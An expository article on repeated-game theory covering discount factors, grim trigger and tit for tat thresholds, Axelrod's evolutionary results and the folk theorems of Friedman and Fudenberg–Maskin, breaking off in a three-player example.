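# Discount factors and the folk theorem: when the prospect of future dealings can sustain cooperation

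## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what the discount factor measures

The "shadow of the future" is the claim that people who would cheat each other in a single meeting can benefit from cooperating if they expect to meet again and care enough about what happens then. The theory of repeated games formalizes this claim by studying players who face the same choice every round and can respond to what the other did earlier.

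Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the book that made the phrase famous, works throughout with one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. (The name comes from a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to keep silent or blame the other.) In Axelrod's version the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

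| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T = 5, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod also requires 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

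### A single meeting

If the other player cooperates, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 5. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0 and defecting brings 1. Defecting is better in both cases, so a player can choose it without judging the other's character. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. The other player has the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

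Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Each is better off keeping its own barriers whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they removed all the barriers. An enforceable treaty would solve the problem, but Axelrod rules out such remedies to study the hard case. The players cannot bind themselves in advance, see the other's move before choosing, walk away, or change each other's payoffs. The payoffs already include whatever concern each player has for the other, so appealing to that concern does not resolve the dilemma.

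### Why a known last round matters

Repetition lets players punish cheating in later rounds, but this does not sustain cooperation if both players know when the game will end. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through the case of 20 rounds. In round 20, there is no later round to affect, so both players defect as they would in a single game. In round 19, cooperating would be worthwhile only if it led the other player to cooperate in round 20. It cannot, so both defect in round 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 18 and each earlier round, back to the first. Each player ends with 20 points, compared with 60 if both had cooperated throughout. The result is the same in a longer game if both players know when it will end.

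This reasoning from the last round back to the first is called backward induction. It differs from the argument about a single meeting because constant defection does not dominate in the repeated game. Suppose one player cooperates until the other first defects, then defects in every round after that. Over 20 rounds, constant defection against this player earns 5 + 19 = 24 points, while cooperating 19 times and defecting in the last round earns 57 + 5 = 62. The induction therefore depends on what each player expects of the other. Each must believe that the other is rational, that the other believes the same of them, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out the odder requirement that, after 18 rounds of unbroken cooperation, each player must still be sure that the other will defect in the next one, though the other has never done so. Real people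 often cooperate until near the end of long games of known length, and theorists have found several ways to relax the assumptions so that cooperation can survive in such games.

Uncertainty about which round is the last blocks the backward induction only if the game has no fixed date by which it must end. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that will end at some uncertain date before a fixed date T from one that has a constant chance of stopping after every round. In the first game, anyone who reached the last possible round would defect there, so cooperation unravels as before. In the second, there is no last possible round from which to reason backward, and players who have already met a thousand times have the same prospects as they did at the start.

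One objection, which the Encyclopedia traces to Gregory Kavka in 1983, is that every real relationship has an upper limit on its number of dealings. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve the same customer more than a trillion times. If both of them know that, it seems the induction could start at the trillionth sale. The constant-chance model has no such limit, since the chance of a trillionth sale is tiny but still above zero. That is false of mortal people, but the alternative is hardly more realistic. Even without a fixed limit, players could start the induction from any stage after which another meeting becomes and stays too unlikely to be worth protecting, but they would have to be able to calculate that stage, and each would have to know that the other had calculated it too. The constant chance seems the better approximation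 for a shopkeeper and a regular customer, neither of whom knows which transaction will be their last, but it is a poor one for a contract with an expiry date.

Without a known last round, one argument for defecting no longer applies, but players have a reason to cooperate only if later rounds matter enough to them relative to the present one.

### Adding up payoffs over time

The usual way to measure how much they count is a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one round from now relative to the same payoff today. (Axelrod writes it w.) A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², one three rounds away δ³, and so on. If a player receives x₀ now, x₁ next round, x₂ after that and so on without end, the discounted sum is

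x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + δ³x₃ + …

For a constant payoff, the infinite sum has a simple value, which Slantchev (2004) derives in *Game Theory*. The sum of the weights is z = 1 + δ + δ² + …. Multiplying by δ gives δz = δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second series from the first leaves z − δz = 1, so z = 1/(1 − δ). One point per round forever is worth 2 points at δ = 0.5 and 10 points at δ = 0.9. Mutual cooperation forever, at 3 points a round, is worth 30 points at δ = 0.9.

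Totals like 30 are hard to compare with the numbers in the payoff table, and they grow with δ even when the play stays the same. Multiplying the sum by (1 − δ) fixes both problems. The result is the average payoff, which for constant cooperation is 3 at every δ. Since the multiplier is the same positive number for every strategy, it doesn't change which strategy earns more.

When payoffs vary from round to round, the average payoff is a weighted mean, with weight 1 − δ on the present round and weight δ on everything after it. A player who gets the temptation payoff once and the mutual defection payoff from then on receives the stream 5, 1, 1, 1 and so on. At δ = 0.9 the average payoff is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. At δ = 0.2 it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The same stream is therefore much worse than steady cooperation at δ = 0.9 and clearly better at δ = 0.2.

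### Patience and the chance of another round

Axelrod gives two reasons why the future counts for less than the present. People tend to value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it. The players may also never meet again, if one of them moves away, changes jobs, dies or goes bankrupt.

Either reason can produce δ by itself. On the first reading δ is patience, and it works like an interest rate: a player who discounts at a rate r per round has δ = 1/(1 + r), so 5 percent a round corresponds to about 0.95. Rasmusen's extreme case is a real interest rate of 1,000 percent a year, at which next year is practically irrelevant. The yearly δ is then about 0.09. On the second reading the player cares about later rounds just as much as the present one, and δ is the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*,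 present these as equivalent interpretations of one number. (Reinforcement learning, the training of software by reward, uses that number as a parameter of the return to be maximised, as Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out.)

In most relationships both reasons apply, and δ is the product of patience and the continuation probability. If patience is 0.95 and the continuation probability is 0.8, the next round happens with probability 0.8 and its payoffs are then worth 0.95 of what they would be worth now, so its weight is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A round t steps ahead happens with probability 0.8ᵗ and its payoffs are then worth 0.95ᵗ of what they would be worth now, so its weight is 0.76ᵗ. A single δ of 0.76 therefore accounts for both reasons. δ can never exceed the smaller of the two numbers, so a relationship with a 20 percent chance of ending each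 round has a δ of at most 0.8, however patient the players are.

The calculation assigns a payoff of zero to the end of the relationship, although people whose partner leaves usually find another. This simplification does not change how the strategies rank as long as the chance of ending does not depend on how anyone plays, because a fixed payoff at the end would add the same amount to the value of every strategy. It does cause problems when players can leave in response to what the other has done, but the basic model excludes that case.

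When δ is purely a continuation probability, 1/(1 − δ) is also the expected number of rounds. The first round always happens, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. These probabilities add up to the same series as before.

| Continuation probability | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

Game lengths vary widely around these averages. With a continuation probability of 0.9, one game in ten ends after the first round, slightly more than half end by the seventh, and about 12 percent last beyond the twentieth. The formula gives the average number of rounds only when it is applied to the continuation probability alone. The players with patience 0.95 and continuation probability 0.8 can expect 5 rounds, but the weights on those rounds add up to about 4.2.

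Axelrod gives a real example of this from the US Congress. Turnover at each two-year election fell from about 40 percent in the first forty years of the republic to 20 percent or less by the time he wrote. If departures are independent, the chance that two given members both return rose from 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The expected number of terms they serve together rose from about 1.6 to 2.8.

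### How long is a round?

The Congress example treats a two-year term as one round. This choice matters because a discount factor has no meaning until we specify the time it covers. A factor of 0.9 a year represents the same patience as a factor of about 0.991 a month (0.9 to the power 1/12) or about 0.998 a week.

In a repeated game, the relevant length is the time a cheat can profit before the other player finds out and responds. Take two firms that have quietly agreed to keep prices high. If each learns the other's prices only from an annual report, a firm that undercuts has a year of extra sales before the other responds, and the relevant δ is 0.9. With monthly price checks it has one month, and δ rises to 0.991, although neither firm has become more patient. Shorter rounds reduce the per-round gains from cheating and from cooperating in the same proportion, so the comparison between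 them depends only on δ. Quicker detection and response therefore have the same effect as greater patience, and they are often much easier to arrange. The methods Axelrod considers for promoting cooperation include making interactions more durable, which raises the continuation probability, and more frequent, which shortens the round.

Suppose members of Congress can answer a broken promise within a week. If departures are spread evenly over the two years, the weekly continuation probability is about 0.990 at the old turnover rate and 0.996 at the new one. Axelrod describes early Washington as a treacherous place and the modern Senate as one that runs on returned favours. Since both probabilities are very high, it's hard to see lower turnover accounting for much of that change, though it might if each round lasted a full term.

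### Equilibria, and threats nobody would carry out

Cooperation "can be sustained" if it is an equilibrium, and two definitions of equilibrium are in use. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives the basic definition. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because a player who is cooperating can always gain by defecting.

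In a game with several stages, a strategy specifies what the player would do after every possible history, including histories that never occur, so it can include threats that the player would not carry out. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, illustrates this with a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets 300. If it enters and the monopolist accommodates it, the firm gets 40 and the monopolist gets 50. If the monopolist instead starts a price war, the firm loses 10 and the monopolist gets 0. It is a Nash equilibrium for the monopolist to plan to fight any entry and for the firm to stay out, because the firm would lose 10 by entering and the monopolist loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. Yet if the firm did enter, the monopolist would get 50 by accommodating it and 0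 by fighting, so it would not fight.

Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept in 1965 to exclude such cases. A subgame is the part of the game that remains from some point onwards. A set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The plan to fight is not a Nash equilibrium strategy in the subgame that begins once the newcomer has entered. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the monopolist accommodates it.

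The stricter definition doesn't change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Slantchev shows that in every Nash equilibrium of that game, both players defect in every round, so even a threat that isn't credible cannot support cooperation. Without a last round, the two definitions can give different results, because cooperation then depends on the threat to punish a defector. Punishing usually lowers the punisher's own payoff too, so as with the monopolist's price war, it is doubtful that the threat would be carried out. By contrast, constant defection by both players is a subgame perfect equilibrium at every value of δ, however close to 1, because cooperating in any round against someone who will defect forever earns 0 instead of 1 and changes nothing later.

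## Grim trigger, tit for tat and the critical discount factor, 1971 to 1984

Constant defection is an equilibrium however patient the players are, so it is a punishment they would actually carry out. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, built a general theorem on this idea ("supergame" is an older name for a repeated game). If all the players prefer some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, the single game that they repeat, and they are patient enough, they can sustain that outcome in every round. They do so by threatening to switch to the stage-game equilibrium forever as soon as anyone deviates.

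Suppose a player gets v a round from the agreed outcome, d from the most profitable one-round deviation, and e from the stage-game equilibrium, with d > v > e. The average payoff from deviating is (1 − δ)d + δe. This falls towards e as δ approaches 1, so once δ is high enough, deviating yields no more than v. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* gives the threshold as δ = (d − v)/(d − e). If the players have different thresholds, δ must reach the highest of them.

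Friedman's paper dealt only with Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the strategies are also subgame perfect. Once the punishment has begun, each player is making the best reply to the others and can't change what happens later, so nobody gains by calling the punishment off.

In a note under the same title, Friedman (1973) conceded that Proposition 3 of the original paper was not true in general. Its proof relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to continuous functions, but the mapping in the proof could send one point to several. Friedman proposed stronger assumptions under which the proposition would hold. The mistake does not affect the argument about reverting to the one-shot equilibrium, because that argument only compares the payoffs v, d and e.

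### The threshold for grim trigger

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, so in this game Friedman's strategy is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever. Against a grim trigger player, cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting brings T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

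Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

R ≥ T − δ(T − P)

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the critical discount factor is 2/4 = 0.5, where cooperating and defecting are both worth 6 points. At δ = 0.6 cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, while at δ = 0.4 cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. Postponing the defection doesn't help, since a player who has cooperated for ten rounds faces the same comparison as at the start.

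"Anyone" includes the player using the strategy, which matters for subgame perfection. Axelrod calls grim trigger "permanent retaliation" and describes a version that responds only to the other player's defections. Under that version, a player who defected by mistake is supposed to go back to cooperating, even though the opponent will now defect forever. The player would do better by defecting, so this version isn't subgame perfect.

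The critical discount factor is the immediate gain from defecting, T − R, divided by T − P, which is the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round, R − P. Raising R from 3 to 4 halves the threshold to 0.25. Raising P from 1 to 2 increases it to 0.67, because the players lose less when cooperation ends. Axelrod notes that a fairly small change in payoffs can make cooperation stable without removing the dilemma. For example, a fine of half a point for every defection would change T to 4.5 and P to 0.5. Defection would still be the better choice in a single meeting, but the threshold would fall to 0.375.

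A harsher threat would not lower the threshold in this game. A player who defects in every round gets at least P each time whatever the other does, so, as MIT OpenCourseWare explains, no equilibrium can give anyone a lower average than that. Grim trigger already holds a defector to P. (Other games do allow punishments worse than a one-shot equilibrium.)

Below 0.5, then, no equilibrium has permanent mutual cooperation, and players who do not randomise cannot both cooperate even once. Each player could earn 2 extra points by defecting now, so each would cooperate only if they expected to average more than 3 points a round from the next round onwards. They cannot both average that much, because together they never earn more than 6 points a round.

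### Taking turns below the threshold

Less patient players can still take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects and the roles swapping each round. Suppose any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. The tempting moment comes when a player is due to cooperate against a defector. Sticking to the pattern brings S now, T next round, S after that and so on, while defecting brings P forever. The condition is

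(S + δT)/(1 − δ²) ≥ P/(1 − δ)

Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this becomes S + δT ≥ (1 + δ)P, or

δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs the threshold is only 0.25. The player whose turn it is to defect has no reason to deviate, because cooperating would bring 3 instead of 5 and trigger the punishment.

Taking turns is easier to sustain than mutual cooperation because the player due to cooperate would gain only 1 point by defecting, rather than 2, and will get 5 in the next round by cooperating now. But it gives the players a lower combined payoff and divides it less equally. At δ = 0.4, whoever defects first averages about 3.57 and the other player about 1.43, so each would prefer to defect first. Both still do better than the 1 they would get from constant defection.

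Not every prisoner's dilemma has this middle range. Fudenberg and Maskin mention one in which constant defection is the only equilibrium until δ reaches 0.5, when many others become possible at once. Payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 produce this result because grim trigger and taking turns both have a threshold of 0.5.

### How many firms can share a monopoly price?

Friedman's argument also applies to firms that keep prices high without a contract. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and buyers go to whichever is cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit π and each gets π/n. A firm that undercuts the others very slightly takes almost all of π for one round. After that, competition drives the price down to cost and everyone earns nothing. Putting these payoffs into the general formula gives

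δ ≥ (π − π/n)/(π − 0) = 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a δ of 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Each additional firm reduces a loyal firm's share of π, but a firm that undercuts the others still takes almost all of it, so the gain from cheating grows. Axelrod observes that firms in a comfortable industry try to keep newcomers out, and attributes this to the more frequent dealings within a small group. Firms would have a reason to do so even if the frequency of dealings stayed the same, because a smaller group needs a lower δ.

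More frequent price checks raise δ and so make larger cartels sustainable. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 a year could sustain a cartel of ten with annual checks and one of 114 with monthly checks. A secret agreement among 114 firms is hard to believe, and the assumption most likely to be wrong is that every firm would notice every price cut.

### Tit for tat must deter two kinds of defector

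Grim trigger ends cooperation for good after one defection, and Axelrod considers it too harsh. He invited game theorists and others to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, won both the first tournament and a larger second one. Grim trigger did poorly against many programs because it never cooperated again with opponents that defected occasionally but would have stopped defecting once punished.

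Axelrod then asked whether tit for tat could survive once everybody was using it. He published the answer in 1981, in one article of his own and another with the biologist William Hamilton, and set out the proof in the 1984 book. He imagined a population that uses a single strategy and a newcomer who tries a different one. The newcomer's strategy invades if it scores more against the natives than they score against each other. A strategy is "collectively stable" if no other strategy can invade it, which is equivalent to saying that both players using it is a Nash equilibrium.

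Infinitely many strategies could invade a population playing tit for tat, but only three cases need checking, because tit for tat depends only on the opponent's previous move. The newcomer's prospects at any point depend only on whether the tit for tat player is about to cooperate or defect. If the newcomer's best move against a player about to cooperate is to cooperate, the same will be true in every later round, and the newcomer does as well as the rest of the population. If the best move is to defect, the tit for tat player will defect next. The newcomer must then choose between defecting again, which leads to constant defection, and cooperating, which restores the original situation and leads to an endless alternation of defection and cooperation. If neither of these plans does better than steady cooperation, no other strategy can.

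Constant defection gets T once and P from then on, just as it does against grim trigger, so deterring it requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The alternator gets T, S, T, S and so on. To deter this plan,

(T + δS)/(1 − δ²) ≤ R/(1 − δ)

T + δS ≤ (1 + δ)R

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

Tit for tat is collectively stable if and only if δ meets both conditions. With the standard payoffs, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.667, and the alternator is harder to deter because it requires the higher one. The table gives each plan's total discounted score against tit for tat.

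| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.3 | 4.29 | 5.43 | 5.49 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 26.32 |

Axelrod's book gives the alternator 6.2 points at δ = 0.3, which appears to be an arithmetic error, but the ranking is right. At δ = 0.6 tit for tat earns 7.5 points against itself and would keep out constant defectors, but the alternator earns 7.81 and invades. Grim trigger is stable at the same δ because it never cooperates again after a defection. Tit for tat lets the alternator restore cooperation after each defection by accepting a single round at 0, and 5 followed by 0 is better than 3 followed by 3 when δ is below two thirds.

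### Would a tit for tat player carry out the threat?

Even when δ is above two thirds, tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. If one player defects once, perhaps by accident, tit for tat makes the two players take turns defecting forever. The player about to retaliate gets 5/(1 − δ²) from this alternation. Cooperating once instead would restore mutual cooperation, worth 3/(1 − δ). Retaliation is therefore worthwhile only if 5 ≥ 3(1 + δ), which requires δ to be at most two thirds, whereas resisting invasion requires δ to be at least two thirds.

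The only remaining candidate is δ = 2/3, and another history rules it out. After a round of mutual defection, tit for tat has both players defect forever, which is worth 3 points to each. A player who instead cooperated once and then returned to tit for tat would get 0, then 5, then 0 and so on, worth 6 points. So with these payoffs, tit for tat is not subgame perfect at any δ.

With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, MIT OpenCourseWare finds that tit for tat passes every test only at δ = 0.2. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that tit for tat can do so only when T + S = R + P and δ takes one particular value for those payoffs, at which every possible sequence of moves is an equally good reply to tit for tat. The standard payoffs don't meet the first condition, since 5 + 0 is not 3 + 1.

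This is a serious defect in a plan for people who think ahead, because the player who is supposed to retaliate would rather not. It matters less for Axelrod's purposes, since his evolutionary argument allows players to follow habits or instincts without calculating. The endless feud is a problem in either case. Axelrod compares it to family feuds in Albania and the Middle East that go on for decades, and suggests returning only nine tenths of a tit for a tat so that the retaliation eventually dies out.

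### Starting from a population of defectors

A population of constant defectors is collectively stable at every δ. A lone tit for tat player gets 0 in the first round against each defector and 1 in every later round. At δ = 0.9 its discounted total is 9 points, while the defectors get 10 from one another.

Newcomers can do better if they arrive as a group and deal with each other some of the time. Two tit for tat players who meet earn 30 points each. If a share p of a newcomer's dealings is with other newcomers, tit for tat does better than the natives when

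30p + 9(1 − p) > 10

which requires p to be more than 1/21, or just under 5 percent. For a general δ the required share is (1 − δ)/(3 − δ) with these payoffs. It rises to a fifth at δ = 0.5. Axelrod's illustration is a business school class whose graduates all learn to cooperate first and to return cooperation from other firms. They would be glad of the lesson as long as they did not scatter so widely that they hardly ever dealt with each other.

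The argument depends on that clustering. The newcomers must meet each other in one out of twenty of their dealings, yet be so rare that the defectors almost never meet one. If everyone met at random, tit for tat players would need to make up more than 1/17 of the population at δ = 0.9 before they did better than the defectors. The model doesn't show how a handful of them could grow to that share without some way of finding each other.

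Clusters cannot invade an established population of tit for tat in the same way. Its members already get 3 a round from one another, and no group using a single strategy can average more than that among themselves. A cluster could therefore succeed only if its members averaged more than 3 a round against the natives, in which case one of them could invade alone. Axelrod compares this asymmetry to a ratchet in social evolution, but it holds only above δ = 0.667. At δ = 0.5, a cluster of tit for tat players with slightly more than a fifth of their dealings inside the group can invade a population of defectors, but once tit for tat has taken over, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can invade it.

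Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) raised a different objection in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. They showed that no pure strategy, meaning one without randomising, is evolutionarily stable. Evolutionary stability, biologists' usual standard, is stricter than Axelrod's about ties. If a newcomer does as well against the natives as they do against each other, the natives must do better against the newcomer than newcomers do among themselves. In a note in his book, Axelrod treats the two standards as equivalent for strategies that never defect first. But someone who always cooperates ties with tit for tat in every pairing, so tit for tat has no advantage that would drive such players out.

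A third strategy can break these ties and determine which of the tied strategies spreads. Suppose δ is 0.9 and most people play tit for tat, but a few play a suspicious version that defects in the first round. Against a suspicious player, tit for tat ends up alternating defections and earns 23.7 points. A more tolerant player, who retaliates only after two defections in a row, ignores the first defection and earns 27. Tit for tat and the tolerant strategy do equally well against everyone else, so the tolerant strategy spreads as long as new suspicious players keep appearing.

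In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd later showed that the result need not hold if players always have some chance of making a mistake. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided that it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes produce sequences that would otherwise not occur, so differences in how strategies respond to them affect their scores. Ordinary tit for tat fails this test for the same reason that it isn't subgame perfect. Constant defection passes at every δ. Grim trigger passes when δ is above 0.5, although the first mistake would end cooperation permanently.

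### What "the shadow of the future" adds

Axelrod introduces the image of the future's shadow in the opening chapter of the 1984 book, where the chance of meeting again allows the future to "cast a shadow back upon the present". Axelrod uses it again with the result on tit for tat, and a later chapter of advice to reformers has a section called "Enlarge the shadow of the future". Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, uses the same image to state the main finding, that reciprocity can emerge and last "provided the shadow of the future is long enough".

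The "shadow of the future" is δ, but the phrase leaves out the payoffs, which determine how high δ must be to sustain cooperation. With the standard payoffs, a δ of 0.6 is high enough for grim trigger but too low for tit for tat. It is also too low for three or more firms to share a monopoly price. Axelrod proves that any strategy willing to cooperate first is stable only if δ is sufficiently high. But a high δ does not guarantee cooperation, because constant defection is stable too.

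The phrase also draws attention to how δ can change during a relationship. Axelrod quotes Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies abandoned him once they thought his prospects hopeless. Customers of a failing manufacturer likewise begin to refuse payment, complaining of defects or late delivery, because they no longer expect to need the supplier. In both cases the gain from a single betrayal may be the same as before, but δ has fallen below the threshold. Partners sometimes have some control over this fall. Axelrod mentions that a legislator who seems likely to lose an election may get extra help from colleagues who want a reliable partner to stay in office.

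Reformers can also divide a large exchange into smaller ones, so that each side has less to gain by cheating at any one step and more left to lose. Axelrod's examples include paying for a large order as the deliveries arrive and Henry Kissinger's arrangement after the 1973 war for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in stages as Egypt took steps towards normal relations. This works only if each side can tell whether the other has completed its last step, which Axelrod calls a major difficulty in arms control.

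## The folk theorems, 1976 to 1986, and their later extensions

Friedman's theorem covers only outcomes that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single game. Game theorists in the 1950s already knew of a broader result, that patient players can sustain almost any set of payoffs as long as each player gets more than the others could force them down to. It became known as the folk theorem because nobody had published it, according to Wikipedia's *Folk theorem (game theory)* (2022). The name now covers a family of results that differ mainly in how patient the players are and whether they would really carry out their threats.

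### Which payoffs are possible?

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player a lower average payoff, since the player could always choose the best reply to whatever the others do in each round.

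Sometimes the punishers must randomise to push the payoff down this far. Take a player who wins a point when two coins match and loses a point when they differ. An opponent who always shows heads would lose every round, but one who tosses the coin holds the player to an average of 0.

Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of outcomes yields them on average, and individually rational if they give every player more than the minimax payoff. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates and the other cooperates in only two rounds out of five. The first averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the second averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Both get more than the minimax payoff of 1, so the folk theorem applies even to this unequal split. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, describes the full set of feasible and individually rational payoffs for a general prisoner's dilemma. With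 the standard payoffs, it is a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (1, 4.33) and (4.33, 1).

The theorems usually assume that players can coordinate on a mixture of outcomes using a random draw that everyone can see. Without one, players can approximate the same average payoffs by cycling through the outcomes in the right proportions.

### A punishment that hurts the punisher more

The original folk theorem concerns Nash equilibrium, and its proof takes only a few lines. Everyone follows the agreed pattern, and if one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff m forever. The comparison is the same as in Friedman's theorem, with m in place of the one-shot equilibrium payoff, so deviating doesn't pay if

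δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − m)

where v is again the payoff from the agreement and d the payoff from the best deviation. Since v is greater than m, some δ below 1 always satisfies this.

The trouble is that the punishers may not want to go on punishing forever, or even to start. Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses C or D:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
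| **Play C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Play D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

C is the better choice whatever the other player does, so in a single meeting both play C and get 1. The minimax payoff is 0, because a player facing D can get 0 by playing C. But a punisher who plays D against C gets −2. A threat to do this forever, like the monopolist's threat of a price war, works only if nobody tests it.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1976, and Ariel Rubinstein in 1977 and 1979, showed how to make such threats credible for players who do not discount the future. The others punish a deviator only long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, and then everyone returns to the agreement. Anyone who refuses to punish is punished next, for long enough to make refusing unprofitable. Anyone who refuses to punish the refuser faces an even longer punishment, and so on indefinitely.

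In Fudenberg and Maskin's game, for example, suppose both players follow a weighted public coin, playing C three times in four and D otherwise. Each averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Both could get 1 by always playing C, but a folk theorem has to cover every individually rational payoff, including inefficient ones.

When the coin calls for D, a player who plays C instead gains 1 point. Three rounds at 0 instead of 0.5 more than cancel that gain. But the punisher gets −2 in each of those rounds and could get 1 right away by refusing to punish. If players care about their running totals over a long enough stretch, a threat of 17 rounds at 0 is enough to prevent that refusal. Enforcing the 17-round punishment requires a threat of 87 rounds, and enforcing that one requires a threat of 437. Because players who do not discount give the 437th round as much weight as the first, they can face punishments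 of any length.

With discounting, very long punishments are not much worse than long ones. At δ = 0.99, the punishments in this game must last 3, 18 and 187 rounds, and then the chain fails. A player receiving −2 for 187 rounds would average about −1.6, even counting the return to the agreement afterwards. Always playing C guarantees at least 0, so no further threat could make the player go through with it. At δ = 0.9, a player would lose too much by carrying out even the initial three-round punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the chain fails at every δ below 1, though a higher δ makes it fail later.

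### Two players who punish each other

Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is to have both punish any deviation. Each minimaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the agreement. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts over.

In the game above, this means that both play D. Let δ be 0.9 and let the punishment last one round. A player at the start of the punishment gets −1 now and can then expect 0.5 a round, which averages

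0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35

A player who breaks the agreement gets at most 1 immediately and then faces the punishment, for an average payoff of at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415. Keeping the agreement averages 0.5. A player who refuses to take part in the punishment gets 0 by playing C and then faces the same punishment in the next round. That averages 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315, which is less than the 0.35 from taking part immediately.

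The agreement is worth 0.5 before the coin toss. If the coin selects D, following the agreement is worth only 0.35, but the player still does better than by playing C, which yields 0.315.

One round of punishment is enough at any δ above two thirds, whereas the older chain of punishments fails even at δ = 0.99. The punishment can be short because the offender also plays D during it, so the punisher gets −1 rather than −2 and the offender gets −1 rather than 0. A player who refuses to go along with the punishment faces the same punishment again, so the threats never have to escalate.

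In other games, the punishment must be long enough to deter a deviation, but short enough that a player would rather see it through than play the best reply forever. When δ is close to 1, each extra round changes the value of the punishment only slightly, so some length always meets both requirements. It follows that two players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough, which is Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for two players.

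Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out that threatening a punishment that hurts the innocent player as much as the guilty one may be implausible if the players can talk after a deviation. Both would gain by agreeing to forget the matter, and if they expect to do that, the threat no longer deters anyone. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such threats, because it only requires that neither player would gain by backing out alone. The same objection applies to grim trigger, whose punishment makes both players lose 2 points a round forever.

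The example also shows that repetition can make the players worse off. In a single meeting, each would get 1 without needing trust or threats. In the repeated game, they can average 0.5 in equilibrium, or any other amount above 0 if they are patient enough.

### Why three players are harder

With three players, mutual punishment may be impossible, because the moves that keep one player's payoff low may not keep the others' payoffs low. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the folk theorem fails. Three players each choose one of two moves, and each player gets 1 if all three moves match and 0 otherwise.

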